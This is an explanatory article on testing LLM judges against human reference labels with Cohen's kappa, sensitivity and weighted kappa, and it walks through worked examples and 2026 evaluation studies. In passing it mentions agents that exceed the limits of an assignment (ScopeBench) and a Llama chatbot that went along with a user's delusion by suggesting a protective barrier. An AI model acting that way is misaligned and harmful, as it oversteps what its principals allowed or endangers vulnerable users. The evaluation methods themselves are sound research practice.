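# Calibrating automated evaluators against reference labels with Cohen's kappa and related agreement statistics

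## How a calibration run with two evaluators and reference labels works

An evaluator is a person, computer program or language model that assigns a label to a case. In AI research a case is often a transcript, the record of what a model wrote and did during a task, and the label indicates whether some behaviour occurred in it. Before researchers replace human evaluators with an automated one, they often test it on a small set of cases that already have labels they trust, called reference labels. This test is a calibration run. Researchers often summarise the result with Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960 to measure how much two people agree when they sort the same items into categories.

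### Why researchers check automated evaluators

People use automated evaluators mainly because there is too much to read. A language model used this way is called a judge or autograder. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models keep to the norms of research integrity, two language models each graded the same set of more than 20,000 responses, while three people labelled 1,000. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a comparison of how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them, used automated evaluation because labelling the full set by hand was not feasible. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, lists consistency as a benefit alongside scale, since one grader can apply similar tests to many models.

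The percentage of transcripts a judge flags matches the percentage that contain a violation only if the judge makes no errors or its errors cancel out. If the judge flags 12% of transcripts, reporting that 12% contain a violation may therefore be wrong. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Skewed Score* that autograders have shown mixed reliability and may have systematic biases that depend on the type of response, the scoring method and the subject.

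An early study from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) shows how far a judge's scores can be from those of experts. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink asked language models for step-by-step instructions to genetically engineer a petunia, and a judge scored the answers against a written rubric. The judge rated 86% of the answers from o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, as feasible. Domain experts then regraded a small sample of answers from several models that the judge had called feasible, and downgraded more than 70% of them. The sample was small and the models are long out of date, but anyone who had published the judge's figures without this check would have greatly overstated how many answers were feasible.

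An evaluator can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the rare cases it is meant to find. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines judges used to find faulty items in BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences in which one sentence should be better than the other. The judges matched the majority of human raters on about 94 to 95% of pairs, slightly better than a panel of five people did. Yet a panel of language models flagged only 1.7% of the pairs, while 5.5% were faulty. Even if every flag was correct, the panel missed more than two thirds of the faulty pairs.

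NAAIMES also describes a distortion that no calibration run will catch. Deciding to automate pushes people towards questions a machine can score and away from what they wanted to know. If the judge and the human labellers all answer the narrowed question, their labels can match perfectly. For errors that a comparison can catch, the guidance's rule is to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

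A calibration run, as described here, compares evaluators' labels with reference labels, but "calibration" also has a probabilistic meaning in machine learning. A forecaster is calibrated in that sense if events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes this property from agreement, which concerns whether evaluators assign the same categories. Suppose 20 of 50 transcripts contain a violation, and a judge gives every transcript a probability of 0.4. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish violations from clean transcripts.

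### Two meanings of "two evaluators per case"

Researchers use the phrase "two evaluators per case" for two different arrangements, and it helps to give each a name.

In a paired-labeller run, the two evaluators are people who label the same cases, and researchers compare an automated judge with the resulting reference labels. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, two people independently marked the same records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, and the researchers compared the labellers' consensus with the automated verdicts.

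In a paired-judge run, two automated evaluators judge cases that already have reference labels. *Fig* (2026), which presents a system for eliciting particular behaviours from AI agents in games, ran two judges on 57 cases with usable human labels. One judge used a generic rubric and the other used a rubric written for the scenario, to test whether the tailored rubric was worth having.

A κ between two people reflects those people and the criteria they worked from, while a κ between a judge and the reference labels measures how well the judge agrees with that reference. The κ of 0.58 that *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports for its two human annotators is therefore evidence about how consistently people can apply the scheme, not about the judge. Many studies measure agreement between people first, then the judge's agreement with the reference. For *SciIntBench*, three people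 labelled the sample, with κ between 0.852 and 0.894 for each pair. Their majority label became the reference, and the two judges reached κ values of 0.857 and 0.868 against it. A run with two judges also yields a κ between them, but that value does not involve the reference, so it cannot by itself show that either judge is right.

### Producing the reference labels

A calibration run begins with the criteria, the written rules for deciding which label a case should get. Jarmak wants domain experts to write them, because only someone with the relevant knowledge can decide, for example, which omission from a medical summary is serious. The rules also have to be specific enough for two people to apply separately. "Pass only if every requested behaviour is present and no stated constraint is broken" gives labellers observations to compare, whereas "high quality" leaves each of them to set their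 own standard. *Build an expert judge*, a practitioner guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, describes one designer who takes "playful" to mean creative language and another who takes it to mean bright colours. The word is just as ambiguous for a judge that works from it.

Two other decisions belong at this stage. The first is which label counts as positive. By convention, it is the label for whatever the evaluator is meant to detect, so in a safety test the violation is the positive class. The second is which statistic will determine whether the judge is good enough. The project plan behind *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of machine-written humanitarian reports, required agreement of at least 0.7 but did not name the statistic. All four judges reached 0.7 on raw agreement, the share of cases where two sets of labels match, but only one reached it on κ, so it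 was unclear under the plan whether the other three had passed.

The next step is to choose the cases. A simple random sample resembles the material the judge will meet in use, as NAAIMES calls for, but it can contain very few defects. In Jarmak's example, 20 of every 1,000 items are clear defects, so a random sample of 100 will contain about two, and missing one changes the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. The usual remedy is stratified sampling, in which the researcher decides in advance how many cases to draw from each group, for instance 40 routine passes, 40 borderline cases and 40 defects. The sample then no longer matches the real stream's prevalence, which is the share of cases whose reference label is positive, so any overall figure must be reweighted before it can be used to estimate the judge's performance in use.

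Researchers also stratify by the judges' verdicts. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risky actions, drew both cases on which a panel of five judges was unanimous and cases on which it split, to make sure the sample included hard ones. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a study of agents that exceed the limits of an assignment, an expert labelled 50 failing runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had not. The researchers then reweighted the counts to match the full set. Chrome for Developers suggests a sample of 30 to 50 cases.

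Then two people label every case independently and blind, meaning that they cannot see anything that might reveal the expected answer. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, the researchers hid the model's name, the existing reference labels, the automated scores and the other expert's judgements. The experts in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) saw the task materials and the record of each run, but not the agent's own assessment or the judge's.

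Skipping these precautions can inflate an evaluator's score. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) had crowdworkers label 200 quotations by theme, five people to a quotation. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested. The researchers took each group's majority vote as a reference and scored GPT-4 against it using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the reference's labels that the model found with the share of the model's own labels that were right. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided reference and 0.79 against the reference from people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the difference came from the reference. The labellers also agreed with each other more often. When the suggestions were already highlighted on screen, all five people agreed 38% of the time, up from 8%.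 High agreement is usually taken as a sign of a sound reference, but here it rose as the reference became less independent of GPT-4.

Chrome for Developers nonetheless recommends having a model draft the labels and experts correct them, arguing that checking is faster than judging from scratch. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues gives little support to that claim. People who saw suggestions took longer per quotation than people who did not, though part of the difference may come from an extra question they had to answer. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers on a subjective task may also be easier to sway than specialists. Still, labels that the judge helped to write are a poor test of the judge, so the shortcut is best kept for other uses.

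Two independent labellers will disagree on some cases, and someone has to turn two labels into one. This is adjudication. The agreement between the two people has to come first, from the labels as they originally gave them, because after adjudication there is no disagreement left to measure. The methods differ:

- The two labellers talk it through. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAMIND*, a benchmark of mental-health reasoning, had two trained evaluators label 100 pieces of model reasoning separately and then discuss every difference until they had a consensus label.
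- A third expert decides, as in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*
- With three or more labellers, the majority wins.
- A fixed rule settles it. For *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of how models refine scientific hypotheses, the researchers counted an error as present only if both people had flagged it.

The choice affects the judge's score. Under the rule in *Tiny Moves*, a case that only one person flagged becomes a negative, so a judge that flags it is counted as raising a false alarm. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study in which the same judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases and with the majority of experts on 51%. Both figures are accurate, but readers need to know how the researchers built the reference to interpret them. Jarmak advises keeping each person's original label and the version of the criteria in force alongside the adjudicated label, since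 adjudication can settle a label without clearing up the ambiguity that caused the dispute.

Some cases should be removed at this stage. *AURA-Eval* removed four scenarios from the benchmark because the user's request was too ambiguous to support a defensible label. *Fig* dropped two of its 59 cases because their set-ups were faulty.

### Running the judge

The judge now labels the same cases under the same criteria, which should match those given to the human raters closely. In *Tiny Moves*, the human raters worked from the exact prompt that the model received, so differences in labels could not come from differences in instructions. The people running the judge also fix and record its version and settings, because the model behind a name can change, and a different model is a different evaluator. Even with randomness set to zero, a language model can give different answers to the same input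 on different runs. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which grades coding agents, had the judge score each case three times and rounded the average.

The calibration cases should not have been used to build the judge. If a labelled case appears in the prompt as a worked example, or if someone adjusted the wording until the judge got that case right, a correct label on it is little evidence that the judge will label new cases correctly. Held-out cases are those that nobody looked at during development. *ScopeBench* reports that one of its checks lacked them. The 100 human-reviewed runs in that check were available while the team wrote the rubric, so the resulting figures measure fit to those runs rather than performance on new ones.

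Judges sometimes give no usable answer, and the rule for counting these cases can change which judge agrees more often with the reference labels. In *Fig*, the generic judge failed or abstained once and the tailored judge eight times. If these cases count as errors, the generic judge agreed with the reference on 49 of 57 cases (86.0%) and the tailored judge on 44 (77.2%). On the 49 cases that both judges answered, the tailored judge agreed with the reference on 44 and the generic judge on 43.

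### From labels to tables

A small, invented example of a paired-judge run illustrates the arithmetic. Two judges, A and B, have each read the same 50 transcripts of an AI agent, and each flagged those in which it judged that the agent had broken a rule. People have already adjudicated a reference label for every transcript, with 20 labeled as violations (the positive class) and 30 as clean.

| Reference label | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags | Total |
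|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 12 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Clean | 3 | 0 | 1 | 26 | 30 |

To compare A with the reference, we add the counts across B's labels. A flagged 12 + 2 = 14 of the violations and 3 + 0 = 3 of the clean transcripts. These totals go in a two-by-two table, with A's labels in the rows and the reference labels in the columns.

| | Reference: violation | Reference: clean | Total |
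|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 14 (hits) | 3 (false alarms) | 17 |
| A clears | 6 (misses) | 27 (correct clears) | 33 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Everything in a calibration report about a yes-or-no label comes from four counts like these. The simplest summary is raw agreement:

(14 + 27) / 50 = 0.82

A and the reference gave the same label to 41 of 50 transcripts. Some of those matches would have occurred by chance even if A had ignored the transcripts. Expected agreement is the raw agreement that two evaluators would reach, on average, if each labelled independently of the other at its own overall rate. A flagged 17 of the 50 transcripts, a rate of 0.34, and the reference has a rate of 0.40.

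- Both say violation: 0.34 × 0.40 = 0.136
- Both say clean: 0.66 × 0.60 = 0.396
- Expected agreement: 0.136 + 0.396 = 0.532

If both sides assigned labels at random at these rates, they would match on about 53% of transcripts, or 26.6 out of 50. This figure is a baseline, not a description of how A works, and it depends only on how often each side uses each label.

Cohen's kappa places the actual result on a scale that starts at that baseline and ends at perfect agreement:

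κ = (raw agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ = (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532) = 0.288 / 0.468 = 0.615

The numerator is the number of matches A achieved above the baseline, 14.4, and the denominator is the most it could have achieved, 23.4. A therefore made about 62% of the possible improvement over the baseline. It matched the reference on 82% of transcripts, so its κ of 0.615 should not be read as the share it got right. B's κ is a little lower, at 0.530. B also flags 17 transcripts, so its expected agreement is the same, but its 13 hits and 26 correct clears give a raw agreement of 0.78.

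In *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write programs that scan code for bugs, a judge and the human majority agreed on 92.67% of 600 items. The judge labeled 334 items positive and the human majority labeled 332, so the agreement expected by chance was 0.5060. The same formula gives the published κ of (0.9267 − 0.5060) / (1 − 0.5060) = 0.852.

Correcting for chance agreement can substantially change how results compare. In a pilot of 70 cases, Xiao and colleagues compared their judge with the human consensus on several qualities, each scored from 0 to 2. Raw agreement was 0.857 on whether a piece of reasoning was informative and 0.686 on whether all its steps were needed, but the κ values were almost identical, at 0.481 and 0.479. Solving the κ formula for expected agreement gives about 0.72 for informativeness and 0.40 for the steps, so most of the difference in raw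 agreement came from how unevenly the scores were distributed.

The two-by-two table also gives sensitivity and specificity, which measure the evaluator's two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the evaluator marks positive. A caught 14 of 20 violations, so its sensitivity is 0.70. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the evaluator marks negative. A cleared 27 of 30 clean transcripts, so its specificity is 0.90. Each is calculated from a single column of the table. The prevalence of violations in the example is 20/50, or 0.40, according to the reference labels. Estimating it from A's flags would give 0.34, because A's six misses outnumber its three false alarms.

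### What the values of kappa mean

A κ of 1 means that the two sets of labels are the same on every case, and a κ of 0 means that raw agreement equals expected agreement. A judge that flags 10 of the 20 violations and 15 of the 30 clean transcripts matches the reference on 25 of 50. Its raw and expected agreement are both 0.50, so κ is 0. A judge that never flags anything also gets a κ of 0. Its raw agreement is higher, at 0.60, because it matches the reference on all 30 clean transcripts, but its expected agreement is also 0.60.

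A κ below 0 means the evaluator agrees with the reference labels less often than expected by chance. If an evaluator flagged 5 of 20 violations and 20 of 30 clean transcripts, raw agreement would be 0.30 against an expected 0.50, and κ would be −0.4. A clearly negative value is a reason to look for a mistake in the set-up, such as a file in which 1 means "safe" in the evaluator's labels and "violation" in the human labels.

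κ is undefined when every label from both graders is the same. Jarmak describes two graders that pass every submission. They agree on 100% of cases, but expected agreement is also 100%, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The accurate entry is "undefined" rather than perfect agreement, because the cases gave neither grader an opportunity to show that it can tell a pass from a failure. This can easily happen when the behaviour is rare and the sample is small, since a random sample may contain no violations and the judge may raise no false alarms.

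### Reading the disagreements

The last step is to read the transcripts on which an evaluator and the reference disagree, because the table cannot show whether they have anything in common. A disagrees with the reference on nine transcripts, six misses and three false alarms, which a person can read in an afternoon. For *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person relabelled 521 fields from bibliography entries that a judge had already checked. Agreement was 80.4% and κ was 0.67. Two patterns accounted for 66 of the 102 disagreements. One concerned papers that exist both as a preprint and in a journal. The judge treated the two identifiers as a mismatch, while the person recognised two versions of the same work and chose a different label.

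The petunia study found something similar. The rubric required an answer to name the specific vector, the piece of DNA that carries a new gene into the plant. Experts applied that rule strictly, while the judge tended to accept a generic description, which Pencharz and colleagues identify as a common reason for the downgrades. The disagreement alone is not enough to decide whether to make the judge stricter or change the rule.

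A disagreement may also expose a mistake in the reference. In the invented example, A and B both flagged three transcripts that people had labeled clean, and both cleared five that people had labeled violations. Those eight are worth reading first because either both judges made the same mistake or the adjudicated label is wrong. A few of the 41 transcripts on which A and the reference match are also worth reading, since the table counts them as agreement even if both are wrong.

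## The case for kappa as the standard test of an evaluator

Some researchers want κ to be the main figure in every calibration report. They argue that an evaluator can match many of the reference labels just by guessing the most common one, so nobody should compare or approve evaluators before subtracting the matches that guessing would produce.

### Why supporters of kappa distrust raw agreement

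Chrome for Developers gives two examples of how raw agreement can mislead. Two experts who label an evenly split set of cases by flipping coins will agree on about half of them. If 90% of the outputs in a set deserve a pass, a judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time but catches no toxic slogans.

Raters who favour one label also agree more often by chance, even if nobody is guessing on purpose. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes, discusses a panel that rated cases as appropriate or inappropriate, with pairs of members agreeing on 60% to 82.5% of cases. If two members each answered "appropriate" 80% of the time and paid no attention to the case, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. An agreement of 68% could therefore reflect careful work or none, and readers can't tell which unless they know how often each member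 used each label. A companion page, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, concludes that the proportion of agreement "tells us nothing at all".

Correcting for chance can also reverse a comparison between two pairs of raters. Jarmak describes two raters who agree on 90 of 100 items when their label rates alone would produce 82 matches, which gives a κ of 0.44. Two raters who agree on only 80 items, but use both labels equally often, have a κ of 0.60, so supporters of κ would trust the second pair more.

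Supporters of kappa also want one statistic that everyone uses. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing Agreement on Classification Tasks*, complained that researchers who labelled dialogue were defending their judgements with several different statistics, none easy to interpret or compare. Carletta urged them to adopt κ, as researchers in content analysis had already done. The paper won a 25-year test-of-time award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2021. But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that κ values cannot be compared reliably across studies, because κ is highly sensitive to how common each label is. Carletta's argument is therefore safest when the evaluators have all labelled the same cases.

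### Cohen's statistic and its conditions

Researchers used to measure the reliability of judges by how often two of them agreed. In his 1960 paper, Cohen objected that this ignored the agreement expected by chance. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) quotes his two descriptions of κ. The first is "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration". The second is the share of the disagreements expected by chance that did not occur. For judge A in the invented run of 50 transcripts, 14.4 of the 23.4 expected disagreements did not occur, which gives the same κ of 0.615.

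Cohen set three conditions, and a calibration run can break any of them:

- The cases are independent of each other. Ten excerpts from one long conversation are not ten independent cases, because a judge that misreads the conversation may get all ten wrong.
- The categories exclude each other, so that each case gets exactly one label. A transcript that contains both deception and sabotage does not fit a scheme that asks which of the two occurred.
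- The judges work independently. A labeller who has seen the automated judge's suggestion does not, as the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues showed.

In a calibration run, one of Cohen's two judges is the reference. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) notes that machine learning researchers have long done something similar, measuring a method's success by the agreement between its categories and the observed ones. The formula works for this purpose because it is symmetric, meaning that κ stays the same if the evaluator's labels and the reference labels are swapped. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish the reference from the evaluator, and the assumption that the reference is correct comes from the people running the test.

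Cohen also derived the maximum κ that two evaluators can reach, which is below 1 if they use the labels at different rates. Judge A flagged 34% of the transcripts and the reference flagged 40%, so they could have agreed on at most 94%, for a maximum κ of 0.87.

*A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022), which concerns forensic firearms examiners, offers a simple model in which κ has a plain meaning. An observer names the colour of a light that flashes red, green or blue. On some flashes the observer sees the colour perfectly. On the rest the observer guesses, choosing each colour as often as it really comes up. If π is the share of flashes seen and e is the expected agreement, then:

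raw agreement = π + (1 − π) × e

κ = (π + (1 − π) × e − e) / (1 − e) = π

κ equals the share of cases that the observer judged rather than guessed. In one of the paper's examples, raw agreement is 0.88 and expected agreement is 0.42, so κ is 0.793 and the observer guessed on about 21% of the flashes.

This is probably the best argument for κ, but it depends on how the observer guesses. The paper accepts that real judgement falls between guessing and perfect perception, and that people do not always guess in the right proportions. Suppose 40% of transcripts contain a violation, and a judge can correctly assess 60% of those and 60% of the rest. Its κ is 0.64 if it clears all the transcripts it cannot assess and 0.55 if it flags them all, although its ability is the same in both cases. The gap widens as violations become rarer.

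### From descriptive bands to pass marks

Even readers who accept κ need to know what counts as a good value. Most answers go back to two statisticians, J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, and their paper *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977):

| κ | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
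| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch's paper presents a general method for analysing how reliably observers agree, and illustrates it with an example from clinical diagnosis. They acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the example. They did not derive them from the harm that errors cause. A thesis, *Teaching practices of graduate teaching assistants* (2016), also calls the cut-offs arbitrary, and cites an "equally arbitrary" scale on which anything above 0.75 is excellent and 0.40 to 0.75, which includes a κ of 0.61, is fair to good.

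The bands have since become pass marks. Chrome for Developers tells its readers to aim for a κ of at least 0.61, "the standard for substantial agreement", and not to proceed until they reach it. It labels all lower values "poor", including those that Landis and Koch called moderate. It also warns that a value above 0.80 may mean that the task is too easy or that the experts oversimplified it.

The 0.61 threshold in that guide applies to the human experts' agreement with each other, before anyone tests the judge. For the judge, the guide sets targets mainly in precision (the share of its flags that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity). It applies κ to the judge only in the final test on 15 to 20 unseen cases, and gives no minimum value there. The guide therefore doesn't support a rule that judges need a κ of 0.61.

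A hard cut-off is also fragile. Judge A, with a κ of 0.615, would barely pass. If A had missed one more violation, its κ would have been 0.569 and it would have failed.

Supporters can reply that any pass mark is partly arbitrary, but that one based on κ, unlike a fixed pass mark for raw agreement, at least requires higher raw agreement when more agreement is expected by chance. To reach a κ of 0.61, an evaluator needs a raw agreement of 0.805 if the expected agreement is 0.50, and 0.93 if it is 0.82.

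### A large test of language-model judges

The largest set of results supporters can cite comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 language models from nine providers as judges, collecting about 541,000 judgements on three benchmarks. MT-Bench contains 2,391 comparisons in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. JudgeBench contains 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench contains 2,981 pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer.

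On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its κ. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and say a judge advertised as having 85% agreement has a κ of about 0.48. They recommend that developers treat a chance-corrected figure as the main result.

The two numbers do not fit together, however. The paper describes MT-Bench as balanced between three labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. Expected agreement is then about one third, and the formula gives:

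κ = (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775

A raw agreement of 0.85 gives a κ of 0.48 only if expected agreement is about 0.71. That is impossible if people use three labels equally often.

The two figures probably cover different cases. Norman and colleagues followed an earlier convention and left out the comparisons that people had called ties when they calculated raw agreement, but κ appears to include them. With an expected agreement of one third, a κ of 0.48 corresponds to a raw agreement of 0.65 on the full set. For example, if a third of the comparisons were ties, a judge that matched 85% of people's preferences but recognised only about a quarter of their ties would produce roughly these results.

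Rearranging the formula for κ shows how large the gap should be:

raw agreement − κ = (1 − raw agreement) × expected agreement / (1 − expected agreement)

With an expected agreement of one third, the gap between raw agreement and kappa is half the share of cases on which the judge and the people disagree. At the judges' published raw agreement, that gap would be between 7 and 11 points. Most of the reported gap on MT-Bench therefore seems to come from the treatment of ties, not from chance. Balanced labels lower expected agreement, because two evaluators who guess match less often when they spread their guesses over more labels. The paper, however, says that balanced labels raise expected agreement and attributes the large gap to them.

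The results on the other two benchmarks are more convincing. When two labels are used equally often, expected agreement is one half, and the gap between raw agreement and kappa should equal the share of disagreements. The average gap should then be 21 points on JudgeBench and 9 on RewardBench, and the paper reports 24 and 10. The fit is worse for some of the strongest judges. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the JudgeBench labels on only 3.6% of the cases counted, yet its reported gap is 12.3 points, so a difference in the cases counted may affect JudgeBench too.

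κ was lower than raw agreement for every judge, as it must be for any judge that makes mistakes and has an expected agreement above zero. The changes in ranking between benchmarks are more informative. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 by κ on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax's M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks.

Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the judges' κ values on MT-Bench lie within 13.5 points of each other and a tiny difference can change a judge's rank. Llama's fall is more meaningful. On MT-Bench its κ was 0.465, close to the 0.489 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but on JudgeBench Llama's κ was 0.283 and Claude's was 0.875. A developer who chose Llama for its MT-Bench result would have had a poor judge of mathematics or code.

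But raw agreement also shows this. Llama's raw agreement on JudgeBench was 66%, against 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. Ranking all 21 judges on JudgeBench by raw agreement instead of κ moves none of them by more than three places. The judges evaluated the same cases and mostly had similar expected agreement, so correcting for chance changed their scores much more than their order. The results are good evidence for testing a judge on material similar to what it will evaluate in use, but weaker evidence that raw agreement picks the wrong judge.

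### Why correlation is not enough

When an evaluator gives scores instead of yes-or-no labels, researchers often report a correlation. Pearson's correlation, r, is 1 when one set of scores rises in a straight line with the other. It does not measure whether the scores are the same.

Suppose a person and a judge score eight answers from 1 to 5, and the judge is always one point too generous:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
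|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The person's and the judge's scores are perfectly correlated, but their raw agreement is zero. Expected agreement is 3 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.1875, because both give each of the scores 2, 3 and 4 a quarter of the time, so κ is (0 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875) = −0.23. If an answer needs at least a 3 to pass, the person passes four answers and the judge passes six.

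In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) designed a two-stage test for this problem. They used 54 language models as judges to score 1,994 answers against known correct ones, and three human experts also scored every answer. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. Han and colleagues then compared the judge's κ with each expert to the experts' κ with one another. Of the 54 judges, 36 met the correlation threshold, but only 27 of those agreed with the experts closely enough to reach the top tier.

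The paper illustrates the difference with a judge that, like the generous one above, is hypothetical. It scores answers about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1, and has a correlation of 0.95 but a κ of 0.45. Among the real judges, the two measures mostly agreed, and the four judges that agreed best with the experts were all in the top five on correlation. The κ stage mattered for judges further down the list.

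Correlation can still be the better measure for some purposes. If someone only wants to know which of two systems gives better answers, a judge that scores both one point too high will still rank them correctly. The error is also easy to correct by subtracting a point. Agreement matters when the score itself has consequences, such as determining whether a model passes a safety test.

Anyone who reports κ for scores should also state whether it was weighted. Ordinary κ treats a score of 4 against 5 as no better than 1 against 5. Weighted κ gives partial credit for near misses, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that it therefore takes association into account as well as agreement. With quadratic weights, which penalise each disagreement by the square of the difference, the generous judge's κ rises from −0.23 to 0.71, which counts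 as "substantial" agreement even though the judge never gave the right score.

With two labels, correlation and κ are nearly equal as long as the judge and the reference use the labels at similar rates. Judge A's correlation with the reference is 0.62, almost the same as its κ. The warning about correlation applies mainly to scales with three or more points.

### What one overall kappa can hide

Published κ values for judges are often high. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviewed ten studies that used κ to compare a judge with human experts, and found values from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. Most of these judges would meet a pass mark of 0.61.

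The study with the lowest kappa, 0.59, reported a raw agreement of 0.80. Together these values imply an expected agreement of about 0.51, close to what two equally used labels would produce. If there were only two labels, the gap between kappa and raw agreement is the ordinary effect of correcting for chance, and it doesn't need the explanation the review suggests, that one rating dominates.

In another of the ten studies, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and reached a κ of 0.78 against human annotators. When the researchers altered the concepts, its κ fell to 0.24. The same judge would therefore count as substantially reliable or barely fair depending on which cases were in the calibration set.

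The criteria can matter just as much. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to people with psychosis, using 64 responses from four models to messages that described delusions or hallucinations. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Their κ was 0.80, at the edge of a Landis and Koch band, and the paper calls it "substantial" in one place and "almost perfect" in another. The two then settled their disagreements to produce the reference labels.

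Reese and colleagues chose κ over F1 because they expected their judges to answer "no" much more often than "yes", and considered κ more robust when labels are uneven. The three judges had overall κ values of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. On individual criteria, the values ranged from 0.34 for one judge to 1.00 for another. A majority vote of the three had an overall κ of 0.74. Its κ was 0.97 on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion, which Reese and colleagues think is harder to judge because it is more abstract.

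This criterion is also one of the most important. One user in the study believed that hostile forces were trying to steal their magical powers, and a Llama model suggested creating a protective barrier. Someone who approved the jury because of its overall κ would be relying on it to catch responses like this, even though its agreement with the reference on this criterion was only fair.

Pooling labels from different criteria can produce a high κ for a judge that cannot tell good responses from bad ones. Suppose there are two criteria with 50 cases each, and the right answer is "yes" for 45 cases on the first and 5 on the second. A judge that always answers "yes" on the first criterion and "no" on the second, whatever the response, has a κ of 0 on each. But across all 100 labels it is right 90 times, and both the judge and the reference answer "yes" half the time, so expected agreement is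 0.50 and the pooled κ is 0.80. Calculating κ separately for each criterion reveals the problem, but each value is then based on fewer labels (64 instead of 448 in the psychosis study).

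## The case for a different chance correction

Some statisticians agree that raw agreement needs a correction for chance but think κ uses the wrong baseline. When one label is much more common than the other, Cohen's expected agreement is so high that a few disagreements can bring κ close to zero. Most of the alternative coefficients that critics have proposed change only the expected agreement in Cohen's formula.

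### The two paradoxes

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two situations in which κ gives results that few people expect. In the first, evaluators agree on almost every case, but κ is low.

In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) reanalyse the judgements of two veterinary eye specialists, who decided from each eye whether a dog was fit to breed. The specialists agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, and both said yes for 52 of those, but their κ was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues changed the counts so that the agreements were split almost evenly between yes and no, keeping the seven disagreements, κ rose to 0.77.

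| | Both yes | Split | Both no | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eyes | 52 | 7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Left eyes, rebalanced | 27 | 7 | 26 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Right eyes | 51 | 1 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The reason is easier to see if the formula for κ is written in terms of disagreements:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreements / disagreements expected by chance)

Both specialists said yes so often for the left eyes that chance alone would produce only 8.5 disagreements, compared with 30.2 in the rebalanced set. Seven disagreements are therefore about 82% of the number expected by chance for the left eyes, but only about 23% in the rebalanced set.

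The labels for the right eyes were nearly as one-sided as those for the left, yet κ was 0.91, because the specialists disagreed on one eye when 11.6 disagreements would be expected by chance. When one label dominates, each disagreement lowers κ more, but κ can still be high if disagreements are rare enough.

κ can even be negative when raw agreement is high. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) include a case in which two evaluators both say yes to 90 of 100 cases, split on 10 and never both say no. They agree 90% of the time, and their κ is −0.05.

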